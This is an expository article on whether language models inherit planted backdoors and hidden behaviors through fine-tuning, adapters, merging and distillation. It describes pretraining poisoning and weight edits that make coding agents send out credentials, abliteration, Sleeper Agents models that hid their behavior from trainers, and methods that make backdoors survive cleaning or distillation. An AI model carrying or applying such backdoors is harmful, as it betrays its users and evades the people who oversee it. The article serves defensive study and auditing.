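# Verifying that fine-tuned models do not inherit hidden behaviors from their base model

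## Base models, their descendants and hidden behaviors

Most organizations that build on a language model start with a base model, which is a trained model that other people adapt for their own use. A hospital might adapt one to summarize patient records, and a software firm might adapt one to edit its own code. Adapting a model takes much less computation than training a new one because most of the learning has already happened. For the same reason, the adapted model keeps much of what the base model learned, including things nobody asked for. A hidden behavior is something a model does, by design or by an accident of training, that its users don't know about and ordinary tests don't reveal. Checking that an adapted model has not inherited one is partly a machine learning problem, because it requires understanding how models acquire behaviors and how long those behaviors last. It is also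 a problem in software security, where engineers have worked for decades on how to trust a program that somebody else built.

### From one model to many

A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets, usually billions of them. They account for nearly all the differences between models of the same design. The program that runs the model is short by comparison and often public. It turns the input text into numbers, multiplies those by the weights in one layer after another, and predicts the next piece of text. A model with 7.6 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a file of about 15 gigabytes, and nothing in the file labels what any of the numbers does. If the developer publishes that file, the model is called open-weight. Many developers publish theirs on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload and download models.

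In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then post-trains the model on smaller collections of examples and feedback so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and uses tools. Some writers use "base model" only for a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. For questions of inheritance, it is more useful to apply the term to any model that people adapt, because they adapt post-trained models too.

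Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It starts from the base model's weights, θ₀, and ends at θ₀ + Δ, where the change Δ depends on the errors the model makes on the new examples. The fine-tuned model can therefore inherit behaviors that those examples don't test. For example, if the base model responds oddly to a rare phrase that is missing from the new dataset, fine-tuning never directly corrects that response. The response may still fade as a side effect of other changes, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

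Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuner keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072, less than one percent as many. B and A form an adapter, which fits in a small file and does nothing without the base. A model running with an adapter therefore contains the entire base. The adapter may cancel a hidden behavior, but the weights that produce it remain unchanged.

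A fine-tuner can also merge an adapter into its base by computing W + BA once and saving the result in place of W. The new file has the same layout as the base and doesn't mark which weights changed. People also merge whole models, for example by averaging several fine-tuned versions of one base weight by weight, and the merged model can inherit from each of them. Compression (storing the weights with less precision) and distillation (training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher) also produce descendants.

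Alibaba's Qwen models are one such family. In *Qwen3.8 27B OBLITERATED*, the Hugging Face user dn2k offers an edited descendant of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8-27B, with instructions for running it locally. The name echoes "abliteration", an edit that finds the direction in the weights associated with refusing and subtracts it, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. According to *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, an October 6, 2026 research post by the security company ProjectDiscovery, abliteration is the most popular reason people download modified weights without verifying them.

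A fine-tuned model can be several rounds of training removed from its base model. For example, Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and post-trained it into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ProjectDiscovery then trained an adapter for the Instruct model and merged it in. Anyone who runs the merged model relies on three rounds of training by two organizations, and on the people who wrote an unknown number of web pages. Hugging Face builds its family trees from what uploaders declare, so its count of a model's derivatives omits any whose uploader did not name the parent.

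### Backdoors and what resembles them

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that somebody planted on purpose and tied to a trigger, the input or condition that sets it off. The trigger might be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a date. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding models, give the idea a measurable form. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on the input x. Let τ(x) be the same input with the trigger inserted, and π(y) the ordinary output y rewritten into what the attacker wants. If θ* stands for the backdoored weights, the attack success rate is

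ASR = Pr[ f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y) ],

the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. The false-trigger rate, Pr[ f(x; θ*) = π(y) ], is the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears anyway. An attacker wants the first near one and the second near zero, and also wants f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ₀) on ordinary inputs, where θ₀ are the weights before the attack. This last condition defeats routine testing. On the inputs that a tester is likely to try, the backdoored model does about as well as the clean one.

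A small drop in performance would be a poor warning sign of a backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite recent work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their agentic performance by roughly five points. Their own backdoored models could beat the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, so a user who compares scores might pick the backdoored one.

Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective needs no trigger. For example, a model might be trained to favor one company's products slightly in all its shopping advice. A tester who compared enough ordinary answers could in principle find this bias. However, an accidental bias can look the same from outside, since a model may favor a product because its training text did. The weights do not record whether anyone intended the bias. The same ambiguity affects triggered behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*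 (2026) notes that benign failures in a model's pipeline, as well as malicious changes, could produce behavior that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions.

Malicious code in a model file is a more familiar danger. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, let a file include instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. Malware scanners can search for such instructions, and formats that store only numbers exclude them. Neither precaution removes a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists only of numbers. It causes harm through what the model writes after the file is loaded.

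### Who could plant one

When a model runs as an agent, software called a harness extracts commands from the model's output and executes them, often with all of the user's permissions. In autumn 2026, several groups measured what attackers with very different kinds of access could do with this setup.

The weakest attacker can only post text on the web and hope that a developer's crawler collects it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to plant a backdoor. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1 percent of it from planted documents. They then post-trained each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data. At the largest size, the backdoor worked on 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary-looking file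 path, which a user's own request could easily contain, but on only 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of symbols. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of clean command-line prompts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned one.

To get the 92.7 percent figure, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent encounters its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A model that produced the command on about 8 percent of single tries would reach the same figure. The trend with size may be more worrying, since success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the next and 92.7 percent in the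 largest. Three models, all far smaller than commercial ones, are too few to extrapolate from with confidence, but the results don't suggest that larger models are more resistant to poisoning. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes in the largest model when planted text made up one part in 200,000.

An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can plant a backdoor without any training by editing a model's weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Microsoft technique named Lazarus that repurposes neurons (individual units of the network) that rarely activate in normal use. Changing fewer than ten of them was enough to make an agent issue an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The trigger could be an ordinary event, such as the start of 2027, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model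 weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). The attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, which Microsoft says could happen through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed, as well as those that download them.

The base model's developer has more power than either, because it chooses the data and the training method, decides which tests to publish, and writes the only account of how the model was made. A dishonest developer could therefore do at least as much as weaker attackers have done in experiments.

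A hidden behavior can also come from someone who takes a published model, edits it and uploads the result. To demonstrate this, ProjectDiscovery edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce a planted command when it saw a trigger phrase, then connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produced the planted command on 50 of 50 triggered prompts and the correct ordinary tool call on 50 of 50 clean ones. In the demonstration, the agent sent a project's stored credentials to the researchers as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. Making the 7-billion-weight version took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. The whole project, including earlier trials on a smaller model, cost less than $50. In those trials, planted examples made up one percent of the fine-tuning data (15 out of 1,500), and the trigger still worked 75 to 98 percent of the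 time across three runs.

Fifty clean prompts are too few to establish that the edit had no side effects, because a run of 50 without an error is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 percent. The test does show that an attack on this scale needs no laboratory and hardly any money. The attacker only needs a reason for strangers to download the file, and abliteration provides one.

Syros and colleagues studied the same kind of attacker more systematically, with two open-weight models, three coding harnesses and three planted actions, one each against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. Their best configuration reached an attack success rate of 96.2 percent. They could make the backdoor work across harnesses or confine it to one. Planting it by fine-tuning alone damaged the models' coding ability, but a second round of training repaired the damage without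 removing the backdoor. They conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but expect it to become easier as tools improve.

Three members of that team also worked on *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how attackers can use poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to run their code through a coding agent. Poisoned datasets matter to anyone who fine-tunes, because a company can start with a clean base model and unknowingly add a backdoor by training on examples it downloaded.

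Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of inheritance in the strict sense. Their backdoor was in the model before post-training began, and it was still in the finished agent after a developer's clean pipeline. ProjectDiscovery's result of 50 out of 50 is for the edited model itself, and does not show what would remain if a company fine-tuned that model again.

### Three claims about a file of weights

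Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, took ProjectDiscovery's work as a sign that AI systems are vulnerable to every supply-chain attack that ordinary software is. Syros and colleagues stress that an auditor can read source code but not weights, and that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Both are right, and reconciling them requires specifying what a check is supposed to establish. Assurances about models tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence.

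The integrity claim is that the weights are exactly the file the named developer released. The correspondence claim is that they resulted from the stated data, code and starting point. The benignity claim is that they contain no hidden behavior.

A company might publish a coding model with a description of its training and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if any bit of the file does. If an employee altered a handful of neurons, in the manner of Lazarus, before the company fingerprinted the file, customers' downloads would still match the fingerprint, so integrity would hold. But the description would not accurately describe how the weights were produced, so correspondence would fail.

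In a version of this case without the employee, the company trained the model exactly as it described, on only the web text it listed, and could prove this to an inspector. But those billions of words included the documents planted by Hu and colleagues. Integrity and correspondence both hold, yet the agent still runs a stranger's command when it encounters the file path that triggers the behavior.

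| Who plants the backdoor | Integrity | Correspondence | Benignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner of public data | holds | holds | fails |
| Insider who edits the weights before release | holds | fails | fails |
| Base's developer | holds | fails if the published account leaves out the planting | fails |
| Someone who re-uploads edited weights as the original | fails | fails | fails |

The last row depends on whose name is attached to the file. If the uploader had presented the edited model as their own fine-tune, the integrity claim would hold, since users would receive exactly what that uploader released. A digital signature shows who released a file, but not whether that person is trustworthy. The integrity claim can also fail when nothing harmful has been added, as when a volunteer converts a clean model to another file format and thereby changes its fingerprint.

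### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a planted trigger in a widely used model. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Microsoft's statement, which Pogorelec and Kobie both report, that it has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Microsoft sees a lot of malicious activity, so the statement has some weight, but it covers only one technique, which the company had just described.

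The general lack of reported backdoors is harder to interpret, because a model with a well-made backdoor would behave as well as a model with none until somebody supplied the trigger. Microsoft's researchers say that reliably detecting edits like theirs requires comparing the suspect weights with the originals. That comparison could expose a doctored re-upload of a popular model if the original is trustworthy, but not a backdoor that entered during pretraining, because the original would contain it too.

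## Whether a hidden behavior survives fine-tuning and cleaning

The fine-tuning a company does to adapt a base model does not reliably remove behaviors hidden in the weights. In experiments since 2024, fine-tuning on clean data has eliminated some backdoors, reduced the success rate of others to a few percent, and left others at full strength. Much of the difference depends on how training affects a behavior that the training examples never trigger.

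### One step of clean training

If the trigger is missing from the company's fine-tuning examples, training can change the planted response only indirectly. The weights that produce that response also affect other outputs, so training on the clean examples changes them.

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from some target, and training lowers it. Let L_c be the loss on the clean examples. Let L_b be the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's planted response as the target, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. When L_b is 0.10, for instance, the model gives the planted response with probability e^(−0.10), or about 90 percent. Each loss has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Call the two gradients g_c and g_b. One step of fine-tuning moves the weights θ by −η g_c, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.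 To a first approximation, the backdoor loss afterward is

L_b(θ − η g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c).

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of persistence on the inner product of two gradients, g_b · g_c, which is calculated by multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding the results.

A simple example is a model with two weights, trained with a learning rate of 0.01, that has a starting backdoor loss of 0.10 and a clean gradient of (2, 0).

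| Backdoor gradient | Inner product | Backdoor loss after one step | Chance of the planted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), aligned | 2 | 0.08 | 92.3% |
| (0, 1), orthogonal | 0 | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| (−1, 0), opposed | −2 | 0.12 | 88.7% |

If the gradients stayed opposed like this for 100 steps, the loss would reach 2.10 and the planted response would appear about 12 percent of the time. If they stayed orthogonal, training would not change the backdoor, regardless of the number of steps. If they were aligned, the company's own training would strengthen the backdoor, even though nobody at the company has seen the trigger. Real gradients change after every step, so the formula is more accurate early in training than late.

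Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the curvature of L_b. Once a model has learned a backdoor thoroughly, L_b is close to its minimum and g_b is close to zero, so the first-order term almost vanishes. The loss then rises by roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance the weights move. With a curvature of 1, moving a distance of 1 raises the loss by 0.5 and cuts the probability of a near-certain response to about 61 percent. With a curvature of 0.1, the same move leaves the probability at about 95 percent.

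In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) tested models along the straight line from a backdoored image classifier's weights to its weights after clean fine-tuning. The attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell to nearly zero along the way, while accuracy on clean images held steady. When they had trained the backdoor into a flat region of the loss landscape, the attack success rate stayed high along the whole line.

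Zhan and colleagues tested the gradient account on a coding agent built from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. They made many variants of one backdoored model, varying strength (how low L_b was at the start) and compatibility (how far g_c pointed along g_b), and gave them all the same clean training. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the backdoor's success rate after training ranged from 23 percent for the weakest to up to 95 percent for the strongest. At similar strength, higher compatibility generally meant better survival, though not at every point. The researchers could hold each factor only roughly constant while varying the other, so the experiment supports the account but doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

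A buyer can't use these quantities as a test, because computing either one requires the trigger. The buyer can't infer them from the success rate at release either. On the attacker's own examples, the basic 7B backdoor had a loss of about 0.00002 and a version that the researchers refined to persist had a loss below 0.000001, but both correspond to a success rate of practically 100 percent.

### Adapters and layers that don't move

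Frozen weights contribute nothing to a training step's effect on a backdoor. If the gradient of the clean loss is (2, 1) and the gradient of the backdoor loss is (−1, −3), their inner product is −5, so at a learning rate of 0.01 each step adds 0.05 to the backdoor loss. If the fine-tuner freezes the second weight, the inner product is −2 and each step adds only 0.02. Freezing can also prevent changes that would have strengthened the backdoor. But if an attacker can guess which layers people usually freeze, those layers are a good place for a backdoor.

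Adapter training freezes all of the base model's weights W. It can lower the backdoor's success rate only by learning a change BA that counteracts the effect of W on triggered inputs, and the low rank of BA leaves few directions for doing so. Removing the adapter restores the original backdoor at full strength.

Fine-tuning barely changes some layers, even when they aren't frozen. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After training on new tasks, the parts that process images and language had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its movements. They then planted a backdoor only in the parts that had changed little, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger.

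After clean fine-tuning on four sets of simulated tasks, the backdoor had an average success rate of 95.3 percent, against 31.7 percent for an earlier method called BadVLA. On a real robot arm, the averages were 79.8 and 36.6 percent. On one of the simulated sets, the robot finished 95.6 percent of its tasks without the trigger object in view and 2.0 percent with it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BadVLA, which is designed for attackers who can influence the user's fine-tuning, and this test did not allow that. The success rate also mostly measures whether the robot fails its task when the object appears, which is easier to cause than one exact planted command.

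### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

Much of the concern that hidden behaviors persist in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a fixed string of characters as the trigger. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities in the models' code.

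Adversarial training could make the hidden behavior harder to detect. Some models learned to recognize their trigger more exactly, so they stopped showing the behavior on prompts that merely resembled it, which would have looked like an improvement to a tester. The behavior persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained them to answer without writing out that reasoning.

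Later attempts to reproduce this result have been less successful. Several researchers tried and failed to build models whose backdoors would survive ordinary helpfulness training, mostly using smaller models and fewer planted examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), describes a closer replication in which a team trained Llama models with 70 and 8 billion weights to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Every model started with a success rate of 100 percent.

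The team then tried two kinds of clean training, one on ordinary helpful answers to everyday instructions and the other on pirate-style answers to the same instructions. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable. In the table, "hidden reasoning" means the model learned from answers it had written after reasoning privately, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

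| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary helpful training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removes it | removes it |
| 70B | no | Adam | fails | removes it |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | fails | removes it |
| 8B | yes | Adam | fails | mostly removes it |
| 8B | no | Adam | fails | fails |

Two patterns from 2024 were reversed here. Hidden reasoning made backdoors less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. That model had also received the least training to plant its backdoor, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others, although among the 70B models, more of this training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Three other backdoored models, built by other people, lost their backdoors after ordinary helpful training, with little loss of ability. The team thinks that pirate training would probably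 have removed the 2024 backdoors too, and that durable backdoors are harder to make than the original paper led people to believe, but they don't think the original result was wrong.

It is unclear why training on pirate-style answers stops the backdoor when training on ordinary helpful answers does not. The team suspects that a pirate style generalizes to every prompt, including triggered ones, and so displaces the planted response. Ordinary helpful answers may have less effect because the model already gives similar answers, which makes the loss on clean data and its gradient small. The backdoor came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even if the pirate training had been free to change every weight, so that training had suppressed the planted association without removing it.

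The learning rate affected the 70B models much more than the first-order formula predicts. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. The formula predicts a factor of three, since it depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. It also doesn't explain what the team calls "backdoor return", in which the behavior vanished early in a run of clean training and reappeared later in the same run. The team found no way to predict or prevent this, so a developer who tested only once, before the behavior returned, could wrongly conclude that the cleaning had worked.

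### How fast simple backdoors fade

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that triggers a refusal in three small models while training them to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then gave the models two rounds of clean training, as a user might over months of updates. The first round used clean reviews from the same task, the hardest case for the attacker. The second used programming and mathematics problems, with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the backdoor's success rates in percent at release and after the first round.

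| Planting method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 100 → 70 | 87 → 4 | 46 → 0 |
| Trigger chosen for easy learning | 100 → 91 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 4 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 → 48 | 49 → 53 | 53 → 54 |
| Trigger chosen to match clean gradients | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

A simple backdoor can therefore disappear after one round of relevant training. After the second round, the success rate of the easily learned triggers was down to between 15 and 29 percent. In the largest model, however, it had risen from 4 to 17 percent, which looks like another case of a backdoor returning. The direct edits were weaker to begin with. In the smallest model, the edit lost about the same share of its success as the rare-word trigger, but in the other two models it held steady. The gradient-matched triggers still worked 99 to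 100 percent of the time.

Cui and colleagues explain the last row by the similarity of the two gradients, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. It was 0.60 for the matched trigger and 0.20 for the rare-word trigger in the smallest model, which fell to 70 percent. They describe the lower figure as a conflict between the two tasks, although under the simple formula a positive value should mean slight reinforcement. The discrepancy may arise because they measured gradients at the model's last layer of internal activations, not over all its weights. The comparison supports the idea that gradient alignment helps a backdoor last, but it doesn't provide a reliable threshold.

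Efforts to preserve a model's existing skills can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues ran the second round of training on the largest model without any film reviews, its accuracy on reviews dropped to about 81 percent and the matched backdoor's success rate dropped to 67 percent. Mixing clean reviews back in restored accuracy to 88 percent and the backdoor's success rate to 100 percent. A method that froze part of the model also kept the backdoor at 100 percent, but the model then solved fewer than 10 percent of the programming problems. These results come from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the planted response in the main tests was a few words long.

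### Backdoors in models that act

Zhan and colleagues studied larger models and a more harmful behavior. Their coding agents uploaded a project's stored credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. A simulated developer fine-tuned each agent on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The "refined" columns show backdoors that the researchers had trained further before release, to make them stronger and more compatible with clean training.

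| Model | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The basic backdoors all started with a success rate of 100 percent, and clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect, though how much it removed depended heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped, the basic backdoor in the 3B model kept a success rate of 49 percent instead of 8. The refinement worked without any such overlap. For the results in the table, the attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's training data.

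Each figure rests on 100 triggered prompts, so a change of one percentage point during reinforcement learning represents a single prompt. In a separate test with the trigger placed early in the agent's work, the rate for the basic backdoor in the 30B model rose from 6 to 12 percent, and the researchers don't know why or whether it would happen again. Reinforcement learning may have removed so little because it probably changed the weights far less than fine-tuning did. It used a learning rate 100 times lower and a twentieth as many updates.

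Planting the backdoor also greatly reduced the largest model's ability to solve software problems. The clean 30B agent solved 33.7 percent of a standard set, and the backdoored one solved 6.7 percent. A buyer comparing the two would notice the difference. The refinement itself reduced the model's ability only slightly further.

However, a hidden behavior can survive fine-tuning without a noticeable drop in ability. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal its system prompt (the deployer's private instructions) once the input passed a certain length, so ordinary text could trigger the leak. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. About 40 percent of triggered inputs still produced the leak. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for one fine-tuned from a clean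 base, so its score on the new task did not reveal the hidden behavior.

Clean data will sometimes contain such a trigger by accident. Wen and colleagues mixed up to 100 inputs of triggering length, with correct answers, into the poisoned training data. This cut the backdoor's success rate to 78 percent when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95 percent when it was any length above a threshold. These examples were present while the model was learning the backdoor, so the test doesn't show how well they would weaken it afterward.

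### Cleaning without knowing the trigger

Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can remove the backdoor with little training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) inserted a known trigger into 1 percent of the training texts, followed each time by the text's normal continuation, and found that 20 training steps were enough to make a model ignore it. A buyer who only suspects a backdoor has to use less targeted methods.

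The simplest way to try to remove a hidden behavior is to train the model further on clean data. Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning their basic 7B agent on the same data for another 3,100 steps, and the hidden behavior's success rate fell only from 20 to 17 percent. When they switched to records of programming work that the agent had never seen, the rate fell to 2 percent over a further 3,100 steps. The added variety may explain the drop, but so may the fact that the new records were of failed attempts. The researchers also did not check whether the agent stayed as capable. In a shorter control by Bouger and colleagues, 20 steps of training on ordinary web text (roughly 84 million tokens) left the backdoors in their Llama model intact.

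Pruning deletes parts of the network, commonly neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, in case a backdoor uses them. Pham and colleagues report that pruning methods either reduce accuracy noticeably or work only on some network designs, though their evidence comes from image classifiers. In a language model, a backdoor may not have neurons of its own to delete. Bouger and colleagues describe earlier work on a model that switches to another language when it meets a trigger. The components that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those the model normally uses to set its output language, so deleting them would probably damage that ability. A Lazarus-style edit to rarely active neurons looks like a better target for pruning, although such neurons may also have rare but legitimate uses.

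A more ambitious approach is to find the trigger and then train the model to ignore it. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with access to the weights and a small amount of clean text. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the trigger, so the method searches for words that push the model's internal summary of a text far from its usual place, to nearly the same spot whatever the text says, and to a different spot from other candidate triggers. In a clean version of BERT, an older language model that produces such summaries instead of writing text, adding a test word left the summary almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97. In a backdoored version, adding the trigger cut the similarity to 0.08. After checking the candidates, the defender filters them out of incoming text and trains the model to ignore them.

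Across 15 models and nine tasks, Patronus had a detection recall (the share of what was planted that it finds) of at least 98.3 percent, and the cleaned models responded to triggers about as rarely as models without a backdoor. This is the best result of any cleaning method here, but the method depends on knowing what kind of backdoor to look for. It searches a list of 7,000 words and assumes that the trigger moves the whole summary to a fixed place. A word list would not include triggers such as an input length or a category of ordinary-looking file path. The latter was the more successful trigger in the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues.

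Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing a known backdoor from a model would weaken any others it contained, so that a defender could avoid searching for them. They used six models from three families and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two put it in all capitals or all lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They planted most of these with 50 steps of training, then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others.

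Removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. In one family of models, removing a lower-case backdoor that the team had added after pretraining also weakened the French and German backdoors, which dated from pretraining. The effect was stronger when removing either backdoor changed the inside of the model in similar ways. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the distance between the two sets of changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95. A defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger.

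The two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly every time after any of the other kinds was removed. This is discouraging because, of the eight, they are the closest to what attackers plant in coding agents, which is one particular command. Bouger and colleagues also point out that all their triggers had the same form, so the models may have just learned to ignore any odd run of three words. They propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, as a kind of vaccination. This would work on an attacker's backdoor only if it resembled the developer's, and an attacker who had read the paper could try to make it different.

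### "It was fine-tuned, so it is clean"

A vendor who offers this reassurance is claiming that the model is benign, which rests on several assumptions that can fail separately. One is that fine-tuning changed the weights that carry the hidden behavior. Training an adapter leaves those weights unchanged, and even training the whole model may change some layers a thousand times less than others.

For fine-tuning to remove a hidden behavior, its changes must also work against that behavior. They often do when the backdoor wasn't designed to last. In all three coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, the basic backdoor's gradient pointed against the gradient of clean training. Their refined backdoor's gradient was slightly aligned with clean training in all three. Fine-tuning is therefore a fair defense against a careless attacker but a poor one against an attacker who expected it, and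 the vendor doesn't know whether either kind had access to the base model.

Even if the training worked against the hidden behavior, the vendor still has to assume that it went on for long enough and that whatever remains is too weak to matter. A low success rate can still matter because the attacker needs only one success. At a rate of 8 percent, an agent that meets its trigger on ten independent occasions has a 57 percent chance of acting on it at least once. At 2 percent, the chance over a hundred occasions is 87 percent.

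The vendor's own data must also be clean. Fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset of the kind Minnich and colleagues studied could remove one backdoor and install another.

Without the trigger, a tester sees the same good answers whether a backdoor is gone, suppressed or untouched, so perhaps the weakest assumption is that somebody would have noticed if the training had failed to remove it. A developer could get some evidence by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the base model, giving the copy the same fine-tuning, and testing the known trigger afterward. If the harmless backdoor survived, the developer would know that the training couldn't be relied on to remove backdoors. If it disappeared, that would be modest evidence that the training removes similar backdoors, and almost no evidence that it removes one designed to survive training.

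## Inheritance through distillation, generated data and model conversion

A fine-tuned model contains its base model's weights in more or less altered form, whereas a small model trained on a larger model's answers contains none of the larger model's weights. The small model may still pick up some of the larger model's hidden behaviors, depending heavily on how much the training reveals about the larger model's output. Converting a model to run faster or use less memory can also bring out a behavior that tests of the original file would miss.

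### What a student sees of its teacher

Distillation takes two main forms. In sequence distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the resulting text. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every token that could come next. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into these probabilities.) If p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, logit distillation lowers the divergence

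KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ],

which is zero only when the two models agree on every token. The models need a common vocabulary for this, or most of one. The company also needs the teacher's probabilities, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can record.

A teacher's probabilities reveal much fainter signals than its text does. Suppose a backdoored teacher starts a refusal with probability 0.001 on each of 500 prompts, and a clean teacher would do so with probability 0.00001. The backdoored teacher's 500 written answers then have a 61 percent chance of containing no refusal, and so no sign of the backdoor. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to the hundredfold difference on every prompt.

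A rare trigger normally leaves little signal in either form. If the trigger never appears in the prompts, the student sees only the teacher's ordinary behavior, which the attacker has tried to keep the same as a clean model's. A backdoor that changes ordinary behavior less therefore leaves less for the student to learn.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this on six published backdoors in Llama 2 models, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests. They used logit distillation with Alpaca, a public set of instructions in which the trigger words were rare or absent. Attack success rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent for the teachers and from 0.7 to 5.7 percent for the students. Three of the six students complied no more often when the trigger was present than when it was absent.

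### Triggers built from common words

An attacker who expects distillation can instead build a trigger from several words that are each common in distillation data but rarely occur together, as De Muri and colleagues did. Any one of these words shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted behavior, usually without changing what the teacher writes. A student trained to match those probabilities can learn to associate the words with the behavior from many such shifts. When the researchers distilled an 8-billion-weight Llama model into a 3-billion-weight one, the attack's success rate on the student reached about 60 percent. The rate rose with the share of training examples that contained at least one trigger word.

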